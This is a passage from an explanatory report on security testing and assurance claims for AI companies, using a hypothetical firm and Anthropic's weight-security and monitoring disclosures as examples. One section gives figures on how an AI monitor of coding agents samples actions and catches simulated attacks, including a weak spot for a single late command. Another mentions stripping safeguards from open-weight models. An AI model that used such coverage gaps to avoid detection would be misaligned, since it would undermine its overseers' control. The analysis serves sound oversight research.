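Suppose an agent testing Fernhill's security attacks in eight steps of five minutes each, and waits an average of 15 minutes before each step for a person to approve it. The attack takes 160 minutes instead of 40. If Fernhill's team needs 90 minutes to detect and contain the attack, it succeeds with 70 minutes to spare. A criminal's agent wouldn't wait for approval, so it would finish 50 minutes before the team could stop it.

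Pogorelec writes that CREST's report recommends documenting such changes to the test conditions and considering how they affect the conclusions. Fernhill's testers could log every wait and subtract it from the length of the attack. This correction is rough, because the defenders could investigate early alerts while the agent waited. A better solution might be to approve a list of actions beforehand, enforce the scope with a firewall, and have someone ready to stop the agent. The agent could then attack at nearly full speed.

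### How soon a clean result expires

A clean report becomes less reassuring when attackers get better tools. After the consultants' report, there was still a 14.6% chance of a serious flaw at Fernhill. If an attacker had a 10% chance of finding and using such a flaw within a year, the risk of a break-in that year was about 1.5%. If cheap agents raise that 10% to 50%, the risk rises to 7.3%, even though the software hasn't changed.

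AI attackers have been improving quickly. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, the tasks would become nearly six times as long between annual penetration tests. In December, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre considered risk analyses from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date, according to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*.

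Criminals don't automatically have access to the capabilities the institute tested. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of attempts to get around the cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But anybody can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. The AI Security Institute found that open-weight models trailed the best models by 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks in 2025, and by less in later tests. It cautions that the later result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps in capability. If they do within about eight months, attackers could have a model comparable to GPT-6 Astra by the middle of 2027, within a year of a test that Fernhill ran this autumn.

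Some test results stay valid longer than others. Fernhill's limits on refunds and on traffic from the weight servers won't weaken when attackers get better models, although a smarter attacker may find a way around them. A finding that nobody could talk the refund agent into issuing store credit is much more likely to go out of date.

### Continuous testing and human-led assurance

The first argument for letting agents test continuously is that they cost less than consultants. At $168 a run, a weekly test would cost about $8,700 a year in model usage. Two consultants for three weeks, at an assumed $1,500 a day each, would cost $45,000. The agent could also test each software change within days, instead of the change waiting perhaps a year for the consultants to return.

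The bill for the model doesn't include the time spent checking its claims, though. The model users in the experiment by Yu and colleagues produced about 20 claims each. If a weekly run produced as many and each took an hour to check, someone at Fernhill would spend more than 1,000 hours a year checking them. The real figure would be lower, because most claims would repeat old ones, but checking could easily cost more than the runs.

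Supporters of human-led testing can point to the gateway that the model users missed, the 505 out-of-scope actions, and the views of practitioners. Yu and colleagues surveyed 167 people with testing experience, nearly all of whom answered from mainland China. Of the respondents, 85% wanted to keep people involved even if AI became technically able to do the whole job, mostly to control risk. If a test takes down a bank's payment system, a regulator will want a person to accept responsibility, which a model can't do.

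Vendor surveys are weaker support. *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a study by Cobalt, which sells penetration tests, in which the share of organisations relying on AI automation alone fell by 20 percentage points. *Less than one in ten of cybersecurity pros trust AI testing tools* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that over three-quarters of respondents said their AI scanning tools had missed critical flaws. Human testers miss critical flaws too, and that figure doesn't show whether the tools miss more.

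An agent's freedom should depend largely on what it could break. An agent that misbehaves on a copy of Fernhill's refund system with invented customers does little harm, so Fernhill can let it run there every week without supervision. One mistake on the live weight servers could stop the service for every subscriber, so a person should decide what the agent may do there. A threat-led test of a bank is riskier still, which makes the caution of the 11 regulated providers reasonable even if GPT-6.2 Astra is a better attacker than their staff.

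Cheap runs also make it practical to plant flaws and measure how often a tester finds them. Few clients will pay consultants to attack the same system 20 times, but Fernhill could plant ten flaws in the copy and run the agent 20 times for about $3,400. If the agent found nine of them in nearly every run but always missed the one in the gateway, Fernhill would know to send the consultants to the gateway first.

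## What can an outsider conclude from a company's claim to have tested its defences?

A bank that wants to build Fernhill's model into its own app might find only one sentence about testing on Fernhill's website: "Independent experts regularly test our systems." The sentence's value as evidence depends on whether a company with weak defences could publish it too.

Any company that hires consultants to test its defences can truthfully say so, whatever they find. Readers of Fernhill's claim should therefore still put the chance of a serious flaw at 30%, as they did before any test. The claim only distinguishes Fernhill from companies that never test.

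A claim is more informative the harder it would be for a badly defended company to make. For example, few companies would falsely name a firm as their tester, because the firm would object.

### What Anthropic claimed in 2025

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) is a useful example because it is more detailed than most such claims. AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, is a set of protections for models that might help people with basic scientific training make weapons such as deadly pathogens. One part limits what users can get from the model, and the other protects the model's weights from theft. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, as a precaution before it had decided whether the model needed these protections.

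| What Anthropic wrote about the weights | What this supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| It added more than 100 new controls | The company did a lot of work | Whether each control is on everywhere, and whether it stops anyone |
| Outside auditors made important suggestions about the initial design | Outsiders saw the design and found faults in it | Who they were, what they suggested and what Anthropic changed |
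| It holds certifications such as SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 | Auditors compared its practices with a standard | How the controls hold up against an attacker |
| Penetration testers and red teams simulate attacks on it | Skilled people attack the company with its permission | When, within what scope, and with what result |
| 5.2% of employees work in "security and security-adjacent roles" | Anthropic met its own target of 5–10% | Which jobs count as adjacent |

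Only the first and last rows contain numbers, and both numbers are weak evidence. A company can triple its count of controls by splitting each rule into three. The staffing figure is close to the bottom of the target range. At that rate, a company of 1,000 people would have 52 security staff, and it would miss the target if three of them actually did other work.

In the row about the auditors, Anthropic admits that these outsiders found faults, which is some evidence that they were able and willing to find them. But the auditors reviewed a design, so their suggestions can't show whether the finished controls were switched on everywhere or would withstand an attack.

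An outsider can also learn from the wording of a claim. In May 2025, Anthropic called its limits on outgoing traffic "preliminary" and expected them to make theft very difficult "over time", so evidently they didn't yet do so. It also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps. A reader could have inferred that some of the controls had exceptions, a year before it emerged that one exception had left 50,000 people without a filter.

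Anthropic did publish a result for the deployment half of ASL-3. It reported that its bug bounty and other adversarial prompting had revealed a small number of potentially effective ways round the classifiers, and that it had found remedies. It published no comparable result for the security of the model weights. Part of the reason may be that any customer could expose an exaggerated claim about the classifiers by typing a prompt. An outsider could show that the servers holding the weights are weak only by breaking into them, and would then have good reason to keep quiet.

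### Whom the defences were meant to stop

The ASL-3 standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The strength of that requirement depends on which attackers it covers. Anthropic included activists, criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies, "basic" insiders, and state-backed groups that attack many targets indiscriminately. It excluded states that target Anthropic specifically, about ten other groups with similar resources, and "sophisticated" insiders.

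Anthropic defines "sophisticated" insiders by their access rather than their skill. They are employees who have standing access to the systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. At Fernhill, the two administrators who approve copies of the weight files would fall outside this threat model, even if neither knew anything about hacking. Anthropic doesn't claim to be highly protected against such employees, who are the best placed to steal a model, though its controls may still stop them. It requires a second person to approve access to weights, which would hinder a single dishonest administrator.

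Anthropic broadened this exclusion on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. Until then it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company was mainly worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons, which it thought more likely to happen through a trick that bypasses the safeguards than through theft. It also said that only a few employees could steal a model.

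The argument is reasonable for that danger, but it is less reassuring to someone worried about theft by a rival company or a foreign government, which might want only one copy and not intend to share it.

Anthropic's reason for excluding these attackers has since changed. In 2025 it argued that its models didn't yet warrant protection against them. In its February 2026 Risk Report, it wrote that defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved", and in its August 2026 Risk Report it said that no frontier developer could do it. The exclusion looks much the same in all three documents, but in the later two Anthropic was saying that it lacked the protection.

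Anthropic's models had become far more capable in the meantime. thezvi objects that the company still protects its weights only at the ASL-3 level, even though the theft of an unreleased model that the August report calls Model 2 would be extremely bad.

### From required controls to arguments

The policy behind these claims has also changed. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version, from September 2023, defined safety levels and committed Anthropic to pausing development if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. Version 3.0, from February 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the industry. Anthropic argued that if only careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

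Anthropic also stopped defining future safety levels by lists of required controls, which it had found "overly rigid". It now says a developer should make a strong argument that its risks are low. A fixed list goes out of date, and a company can satisfy it without being secure, but outsiders can check a list more easily than an argument. If an employee reveals that one person can copy the weights, a company whose policy requires two-person approval has plainly broken it, while a company whose policy requires a strong argument can reply that other controls make up for the gap.

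The arguments now appear in Risk Reports, which Anthropic has promised to publish every three to six months. The February report lists ten notable controls on the weights, including the traffic limits, two-person approval and a rule that only approved software can run on employees' devices. It describes the purpose of each control but not how often anyone has bypassed it.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* also lists ten controls, but it notes that the public version hides caveats on six of them and doesn't identify which six. These caveats might be trivial, or they might be as serious as a whole cluster without traffic limits. If they are spread at random, a reader who relies on three of the controls has only a 1 in 30 chance that none of them has a hidden caveat.

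Even so, the redacted list is more informative than a clean one. The 2025 report also described its main controls without listing many specific limits, and a reader could easily have concluded that there weren't any.

Outsiders can also learn about past weaknesses from announcements of improvements. In August 2026 Anthropic announced the results of a security effort that began in April and involved about 150 product engineers. It had set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default and reduced the number of accounts with standing access to weights or customer data. So until the spring of 2026, at least some clusters must have let traffic out by default, and more accounts than necessary could reach the weights. Readers of the ASL-3 report had no way to know this in 2025, although penetration testers may have known.

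Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets a goal of completing "a strong majority" of a list of key security improvements by July 2027, but the company hasn't published the list, so outsiders won't be able to judge whether it succeeded. The company also thinks it plausible that its systems could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, before that deadline.

### A claim with numbers in it

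Anthropic's February report makes a claim that is easier to check. It describes a supervisor, a Claude model that reads what the company's coding agents do and flags suspicious actions. In tests, the supervisor caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks from one source, all 37 from a second and 98% of 46 from a third. It also caught all five attacks that staff had edited into real sessions.

Anthropic gives the sample sizes, so a reader can work out how strong the evidence from each result is. With five detections out of five, the true detection rate could be as low as 55%, using the same 95% bound as before. With 37 out of 37, the rate is probably at least 92%, though only for attacks like those in the test.

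The report also shows what the test didn't cover. For most employees, the supervisor ran on at least 10% of code edits and commands, though each time it also read the earlier actions in the session. A single bad command at the end of a session might therefore have had only about a 9% chance of detection (0.10 × 0.91). The supervisor flagged around 10,000 items a week, and a second model removed common false alarms. Staff then read summaries and about 20 full transcripts. Anthropic says it didn't test the second model in this evaluation, so the 91% applies only to the supervisor.

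These numbers make the monitoring look weaker than the claim "we use AI to monitor our agents" would. They are also better evidence that Anthropic understood the monitoring's limits, and a competitor that publishes only the claim may well have worse monitoring.

### The dispute over Anthropic's own standard

Critics have questioned both what the ASL-3 standard covered and whether Anthropic met it. Soon after Anthropic changed the standard in May 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, criticised the change as a quiet weakening of the requirements. In its published reasons, Anthropic explained why it thought the narrower standard was sufficient, but not why it made the change only days before it had to meet the standard.

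In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably in breach of even the narrower version. The standard covers attacks by corporate spies, and Anthropic runs its models in data centres that belong to other large technology companies, some of which compete with it. Habryka reasoned that a cloud company's staff have physical access to the machines, so Anthropic could do little to stop them if the company's leaders decided to steal the weights.

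Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, replied on the forum that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every environment where its models ran, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions. Clinton added that Anthropic couldn't discuss particular partnerships.

The 2025 report is consistent with this reply. It says partners must have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders, code review by several people, and penetration testing. This only establishes what partners have to do, and Anthropic hasn't published evidence that the controls would withstand a partner's own administrators acting on orders.

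The two sides also disagree about what the standard means. One could treat a cloud company's spies as a corporate espionage team, which is in scope, or compare its administrators with sophisticated insiders, who are out of scope. The standard sets no threshold for "highly protected". The most useful evidence would come from a test in which a red team played a dishonest data-centre employee and tried to take a dummy weight file. Both companies would have to agree to the test, and outsiders would need to hear the result.

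I don't think either side's public case settles the matter. Habryka identified a plausible route but didn't show that it works, and Clinton gave an assurance that outsiders can't check.

### What other developers promise

The other large developers' frameworks leave similar gaps. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 includes regular security audits by third parties and public summaries of what internal and third-party audits find. That is a more explicit promise than Anthropic's, though "regularly" could mean every month or every two years.

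The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends security levels, based on RAND's scale, for models with particular dangerous capabilities. These levels show which attackers the company has in mind, but the framework sets no timetable for outside security tests. In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta promised to protect its riskiest models from theft only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Meta would decide what that meant, so almost any test result would be compatible with the promise.

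None of these documents commits its company to publishing a penetration test report. They also change often, so a claim that a company follows its framework needs a date. Anthropic released five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and its policy page still listed the July version as the latest when the company updated the page on 2 December.

### What the law requires

Some laws and standards require tests, some require an independent tester and some require disclosure, but hardly any require all three.

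| Rule | Does it require testing? | Does the tester have to be independent? | Who learns the results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, security chapter (July 2025, voluntary) | Yes, including frequent red-team exercises | Outside reviews where the company's own expertise falls short | The EU's AI Office, with public summaries where necessary |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 (high-risk systems) | It requires resistance to attack, but no particular security test | No | Mainly the company, and regulators on request |
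| The EU's DORA (since January 2025) | Yes, a threat-led test about every three years for selected financial firms | Yes, although some firms may use their own testers for some tests | The financial regulator |
| ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard for AI security (voluntary) | Yes, before release | Recommended | The organisations that will operate the system |
| California's SB 53 (since January 2026) | It requires large developers to describe their security practices, but no attempted break-in | No | The public sees the framework, with redactions |
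| New York's financial-services rules, 23 NYCRR 500 | Yes, a penetration test every year | No, qualified staff may do it | The firm, which certifies its compliance to the regulator |

The EU code helps developers of the most capable models show that they comply with the AI Act. The Act's duties for those models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, but Meta declined. Companies that don't sign must still protect their models and show in some other way that they do.

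The date for Article 15 is less settled. The Act originally set August 2026 for most high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the date for many of these systems to December 2027 at the latest. A supplier that calls its product "AI Act compliant" should therefore be able to say which articles it means and whether they apply yet.

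Unusually, New York's rules also require firms to test their incident response plans every year with the staff who would carry them out. A tabletop exercise can satisfy that requirement. Firms must also test whether they can restore their systems from backups.

The strictest tests produce the least public information. After a bank undergoes a threat-led test under DORA, the regulator confirms that the test met the requirements, but the bank's customers may never hear about it. California, by contrast, requires large developers to publish how they secure their model weights, but doesn't require anyone to test that security by trying to steal them.

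SB 53 gives published claims some force by forbidding large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about how they follow their own frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. GovAI notes that voluntary frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for such laws. A company therefore writes much of the standard the law holds it to, and that standard is hard to violate if it is vague.

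An outsider also needs to know which document the law covers. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and deals with legal duties elsewhere. Its Transparency Hub lists a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Breaking a promise in the policy would embarrass the company, but it may be illegal to break one in the framework.

### The case for secrecy

Companies have a good reason to keep test reports private. A list of unrepaired weaknesses in the servers that hold a model's weights would show an attacker how to break in. Even a list of repaired ones shows what kind of mistake the company tends to make. Anthropic says it redacts its roadmap mainly to protect its intellectual property and to avoid telling attackers too much about its current defences.

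A duty to publish could also make the tests worse. If Fernhill knew the bank would read the report, it might leave the old chat tool out of the test or press the consultants for milder ratings. A company has less reason to do this if it expects the report to stay private.

But secrecy lets companies choose which results to mention. Suppose Fernhill hires two firms that work independently, each with a 60% chance of finding a serious flaw, and publishes any clean report. If 300 of 1,000 such companies have a serious flaw, 192 of those 300 would get at least one clean report, as would all 700 companies without one. Before any repairs, the chance that a company with a published clean report has a serious flaw is 192 in 892, or about 21.5%. If readers knew that both tests were clean, the chance would be only 6.4%.

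Fernhill could avoid this problem by announcing each test before it starts and promising to publish at least the outline of the result. An outline could read as follows:

> In October 2026 a named firm spent 30 person-days attacking our support agent and weight servers, with access to the source code. It found 12 weaknesses, two of them serious. We repaired ten, including both serious ones, and the firm confirmed the repairs. The test did not cover the data centre or our bank.

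A thief would learn very little from these few lines. The last sentence would help one most, but a competent thief would already have thought of the data centre. The bank would learn far more from the lines than from a promise of regular testing. Fernhill could still withhold the description of each flaw, the time its staff took to notice the attack, and anything else that would help a thief plan.

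Meta was much more open about the two WhatsApp reviews, which are public in full. This was easier for Meta than it would be for a company protecting its model weights, because the service depends on outsiders' trust.

### Named assessors and confidential sharing

When even an outline would reveal too much, an outside reviewer can read the full report and publish a judgement. METR has done this for several of Anthropic's risk assessments. In an earlier review, METR received unpublished evidence, including passages missing from the public version. In another risk report, Anthropic said it would ask outside reviewers whether its redactions were appropriate.

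Such a reviewer is useful only if it is free to disagree. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticises part of the February 2026 Risk Report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before fully automating it. METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make, so a reader can see that the reviewer found a problem and that the company was responding. These reviews were about AI research, though, so METR's approval of that section would not have been evidence that the servers holding the model weights were secure.

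Anthropic's current policy requires full outside reviews to be done by organisations with no financial interest in the company and reviewers with no close personal relationships with its staff. The reviewers may criticise Anthropic publicly as long as they don't disclose its confidential information. They see nearly everything, with redactions only for legal reasons.

However, Anthropic has to arrange such a review only if a report covers models past its threshold for automating AI research and hides too much for outsiders to judge the conclusions. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also ask for one, but The Next Web reported in August that it hadn't done so.

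Under the policy, reviewers should also have experience in testing models for dangerous capabilities. They don't have to know how to break into a network, although Anthropic may divide a report among several specialists. Roughly once a year, a separate outside review checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. This review explicitly doesn't judge the substance, so a good result would show that the company published its reports on time.

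Companies can also share results with a regulator, and DORA shows that this can work for very sensitive tests. The regulator can demand repairs and compare firms, but it needs staff who understand the reports, and the public has to trust it. Sharing with legislators is less reliable. After the incidents in Anthropic's evaluations, the company's answers made its critics more worried. The Office of Rep. Casar complained that nothing in those answers suggested that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

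Business customers can often get more information than the public. Companies commonly show SOC 2 reports to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement, and the bank could ask Fernhill for its penetration test report on the same terms. A person with an ordinary subscription lacks that bargaining power and has to rely on what larger customers, reviewers and regulators insist on.

### Questions to ask about any claim of testing

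1. Who did the test, and who chose them? A named firm has a reputation to lose. "Independent experts" could be two contractors who depend on this client for most of their income.
2. What did they attack, and what did the scope leave out? For an AI product, the answer should mention the model, the accounts its agents use, the weight servers and any outside suppliers.
3. How long did they have, and what did they know at the start? Thirty person-days with the source code is a very different test from three days with a web address.
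4. Which attackers are the defences meant to stop? Anthropic's 2025 report answers this unusually well, but only for readers who look up what it means by a sophisticated insider.
5. Did the security staff know about the test?
6. What did the testers find, what did the company repair, and who checked the repairs? A company that reports no findings at all should explain how hard the testers tried.
7. When did the test end, and what has changed since?
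8. Would the company have published a bad result? If it announced the test in advance, or if the testers control the summary, a good result means more.
9. What happens to the company if the claim is false? An exaggeration on a web page may cost it nothing, while investors can sue over misleading statements in a share offering. In Johnson (2026), in *All the security risks Anthropic is worried about before its IPO*, the same company that describes its protections to customers warns investors about hacking and severe cybersecurity risks. Such warnings are deliberately broad, so they don't prove that the defences are weak, but a careful customer would read both.

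## How do test findings change what is spent on security?

A test improves security only if somebody acts on the result, which usually takes money or engineers' time. If Fernhill's consultants report that the support agent will issue store credit without a limit, a manager still has to decide whether and when to fix it.

### From a finding to a budget

First, someone at Fernhill repeats the attack to confirm it. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the judges rejected about a quarter of the claims from testers who used a model, so this step can save a lot of needless work. If the attack targets the model's behaviour, Fernhill also needs its success rate to estimate the loss.

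Next, the engineers look for the root cause. Suppose they learn that the payments team sets a limit only when another team asks for one, and nobody asked when Fernhill added store credit. A limit on store credit would close the finding, but if Fernhill added gift cards next month, those would have no limit either. A default limit for every new way of paying out is the better repair.

Fernhill then enters the risk in its risk register, a list of known risks with an owner and a review date for each. The entry needs an estimate of the expected annual loss. If 40 thieves a year would each take $10,000, that is $400,000. Both inputs are guesses, but writing them down lets other people challenge them.

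The owner has four options, with these invented costs and effects:

| Option | First-year cost | Expected loss avoided | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix: the payment system checks every refund and credit against an order | $120,000 | $280,000 | $160,000 |
| Reduce: cap each credit at $200 | $20,000 | $150,000 | $130,000 |
| Accept the risk | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Withdraw: staff issue all credit by hand | $260,000 | $400,000 | $140,000 |

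The fix is the best option, and its advantage grows in the second year because Fernhill pays for it once but would pay the extra staff every year. Fernhill can also issue credit by hand until the fix is ready. If that takes six weeks, the manual work costs $30,000 and avoids about $46,000 in losses.

Someone has to pay to fix what the test found. The security team ordered the test, the payments engineers would do the work, and the support department owns the AI agent. If each waits for the others to pay, the finding stays open. Charging the support department makes sense because its manager also gets the savings from the agent and can weigh them against the cost of making it safe.

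The last step is a retest. If one repair in ten doesn't work, Fernhill loses an average of $28,000 of the first year's benefit by skipping it, far more than a day of a consultant's time costs.

### Repairs, staff and authority

The three methods tend to lead to different kinds of spending. A penetration test mostly leads to repairs and redesign. A simulated attack usually shows that the defenders were slow, so the money goes to analysts, logs and better alerts. After a tabletop exercise, the company may need to change who can make a decision, or what support its suppliers have agreed to provide at night.

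These expenses can be alternative ways to fix the same problem. In the 2-terabyte example, Fernhill needed 30 hours to detect the theft and another 20 to cut the link, but the thief needed only 44 to copy the weights. A manager who read only the report on the simulated theft would want faster detection. Keeping one analyst on duty at all hours takes at least five people, since a week has 168 hours and people take holidays. At an assumed $150,000 each, five analysts would cost $750,000 a year.

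A manager who had watched the tabletop exercise would try to shorten the 20 hours. Letting the analyst on duty disconnect the servers would cost almost nothing. Getting the data-centre company to act within half an hour might take a contract amendment and a higher monthly fee. Together these changes would make the control work and cost a small fraction of $750,000, but they would not help against thefts that the analysts never notice.

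Cheap changes can still be hard to get approved. A chief executive may be more willing to pay for new software than to let a junior analyst take a product offline.

### What a test is worth

Before any test, Fernhill doesn't know whether the refund system has a flaw like this. Suppose again that the chance is 30%, and that the $120,000 fix would avoid $280,000 of losses in the first year if the flaw exists and nothing if it doesn't. Buying the fix without testing first has an expected benefit of $84,000 (0.30 × $280,000), so Fernhill would lose $36,000 on average and shouldn't buy it.

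A perfect test would let Fernhill buy the fix only when it needs it. There is a 30% chance that it does, and buying the fix would then bring a net gain of $160,000, so the test is worth up to $48,000. A test that finds the flaw 60% of the time is worth $28,800 (0.30 × 0.60 × $160,000). If that test finds nothing, the chance of a flaw is 14.6% and the expected benefit of the fix is about $41,000. That is less than the fix's price, so Fernhill still wouldn't buy it.

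The two consultants cost $45,000 at the rates assumed earlier. Finding this one flaw doesn't justify hiring them, so their work on other systems, such as the weight servers, would have to justify the rest of the fee. Fernhill can also calculate how much it would be worth spending to make them better at finding flaws. For example, if access to the source code raised their detection rate from 60% to 80%, it would be worth another $9,600.

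False alarms lower the test's value. If the consultants reported the flaw in 5% of the cases where it didn't exist, and Fernhill believed them, the company would spend an average of $4,200 on needless fixes (0.70 × 0.05 × $120,000).

The value of the test also depends on what Fernhill would have done without it:

| Chance of a flaw | Best choice without a test | Value of a perfect test | Value of a test that finds 60% |
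|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Don't fix | $16,000 | $9,600 |
| 30% | Don't fix | $48,000 | $28,800 |
| 60% | Fix | $48,000 | $9,600 |
| 80% | Fix | $24,000 | $0 |

In the last row, Fernhill would buy the fix even after a clean report, because the chance of a flaw would still be about 62%. The imperfect test can't change the decision, so it is worthless for this purpose. With these figures, the same is true whenever the chance of a flaw before the test is above about 65%.

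The answer also depends on the period over which the fix is judged. If the fix lasts two years and avoids $560,000 in losses, buying it untested at a 30% chance gains $48,000 on average. The manager would then buy it even if there were no time for a test. A company that judges every security project on its first year will therefore buy too few fixes.

### The Gordon-Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a company should spend to protect something, such as a customer list. In their model, an attack would succeed with probability v if the company spent nothing more. L is the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that somebody attacks, so the expected loss is vL. If the company spends z, the probability of success falls to S(z, v). The net benefit is

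[v − S(z, v)] × L − z,

and the company should keep spending until the next dollar avoids exactly one dollar of expected loss.

The best amount to spend depends on how quickly spending lowers the probability of a breach. Gordon and Loeb assumed that each extra dollar helps less than the one before, and calculated the best amount for two families of curves. One is S = v/(αz + 1)^β, where v is the probability of a breach with no added spending, S is the probability after spending z, and α and β describe how productive the spending is. In both families, the best amount never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. It is often much less. With β = 1, for example, the maximum is 25%.

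This gives Fernhill a rough check on the $120,000 fix. Before the test, the expected loss is $120,000 (30% of $400,000) and the limit is about $44,000, so the fix is too expensive. When the consultants confirm the flaw, the expected loss rises to $400,000 and the limit to about $147,000, which is more than the fix costs. After a clean test, the limit would be about $22,000.

The model also implies that the most vulnerable system isn't always the best place to spend money. In the second family of curves, protecting a very vulnerable system costs so much that the company should concentrate on moderately vulnerable ones. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a practical guide to the model, gives an example with databases worth up to $100 million. The database with the largest expected loss, $80 million, gets $3 million of protection, while one with an expected loss of only $20 million gets $4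 million. The guide assumes that spending reduces risk faster on the more vulnerable database, so a fourth million there would save less than it cost.

Many managers know only the 37% limit, which does not always hold. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed curves that meet all of the original conditions and justify spending close to 50% of the expected loss. If one technical condition is relaxed, the figure can approach 100%. But according to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, mathematicians have shown that the 37% limit holds for a much wider range of curves than the original two, so it remains a reasonable starting point for ordinary risks.

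### Why the limit is a poor guide for stolen weights

Gordon and Loeb wrote that their model doesn't cover losses that could be catastrophic. They assumed a risk-neutral company, one that cares only about the average outcome. A company that would go bankrupt if somebody stole its weights should spend more on security than the average loss would justify, much as a family insures its house.

The other assumptions fit badly too:

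- **The first dollar helps.** If the weight servers have two unlimited links to the internet, limiting one barely slows a thief, who can use the other. The second limit provides nearly all the protection. The model also leaves out fixed costs, such as building a separate network before it protects anything.
- **Attackers don't respond.** The chance of an attack stays the same whatever the company spends. In *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), the attacker also decides how much to invest, and a defender may sensibly spend up to the whole potential loss. The best choice can jump from "all in" to nothing as the system's initial vulnerability changes.
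- **Only the company loses.** If criminals use Fernhill's model against other people, those people's losses don't appear in its accounts. A later version of the model adds them.
- **Attacks come one at a time.** *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) extends the model to attacks that arrive in bursts, as they might after someone publishes a trick that works on many agents.

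The inputs are an even bigger problem. Suppose a theft would cost Fernhill $300 million. If the chance of theft is 1% a year, the 37% limit allows $1.1 million of spending. At 0.1% it allows $110,000, and at 5% it allows $5.5 million. A company can't tell from experience which chance is right, because even at 5% it has a 60% chance of going ten years without a theft. If the theft would also cost outsiders $1.2 billion, the limit at a 1% chance rises from $1.1 million to $5.5 million. But Fernhill has little financial reason to spend the difference unless a law or contract makes it pay for outsiders' losses.

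When deciding how much to spend on protecting model weights, it seems better to name an attacker and work out what it would take to stop them, as in the simulated theft, than to start from a percentage.

### What insurers' claims show

Models like these need evidence about which spending works. Insurers and brokers have some, because they know which of their clients filed claims.

*Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, by the insurance broker and consulting firm Marsh McLennan, matched companies' answers to a security questionnaire with US claims and reported incidents from November 2020 to November 2021. For each security control, it divided the rate of incidents among companies without the control by the rate among companies with it. A ratio above 1 means that companies with the control had a lower rate of incidents.

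| Control | Ratio | Share of companies that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Software that enforces secure settings on every system ("hardening") | 5.58 | 96% |
| Central management of administrator rights on staff computers | 2.92 | 35% |
| Advanced protection software on computers | 2.23 | 82% |
| A target of patching serious flaws within seven days | 2.19 | 24% |
| Phishing tests at least once a year | 1.76 | 89% |

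The first ratio compares 96% of companies with the 4% that couldn't enforce settings on their own computers in 2021. Those few companies probably had many other problems. The analysts looked at each control without accounting for the others, so the ratio also includes the effect of those problems.

One result shows how far this can mislead. Companies that required multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) for all administrator access had about 18% more incidents than companies that didn't (a ratio of 0.85). Hardly anyone believes that the requirement causes incidents. Chance might explain the result, or companies with more to steal may be more likely to require it.

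Marsh's next study, *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), reports that companies that regularly hold tabletop exercises and breach drills were 13% less likely to have a material cyber event. This is surprising, because exercises are supposed to help after a break-in, not prevent one. Marsh attributes the result to the better habits and stronger controls that planning also brings. The study ranked incident response planning fifth among the controls and also linked red-team tests to better outcomes. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) adds that exercises often lead to investment elsewhere in the security programme.

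If that explanation is right, exercises change budgets, and the new budgets reduce breaches. The same 13% difference could also appear if exercises had no effect but careful companies were more likely to hold them. Suppose half of all companies are careful and have a 4% chance of a serious incident each year, while the rest have a 6% chance. Two-thirds of the careful companies hold exercises, and one-third of the others do. The incident rate would then be 4.67% among companies that hold exercises and 5.33% among those that don't, which makes the first rate 12.5% lower.

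An insurer could test whether exercises reduce claims by offering them free to a random half of its clients and comparing the two halves. If 5% of clients have an incident each year, detecting a 13% reduction reliably within one year would take about 17,000 companies in each half. Until someone runs such a trial, it matters whether a source claims causation or correlation. Marsh's press release calls planning a control that reduces risk, while the report, as quoted in Insurance Portal's *Cyber security controls to implement to respond quickly to attacks*, says that basic practices "correlated highly" with fewer incidents.

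Comparing companies with and without a given control is also getting harder, because as a control becomes nearly universal, the companies without it become fewer and less typical. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) reports that the share of companies with a target for patching critical flaws rose from 53% in 2023 to 89% in 2025.

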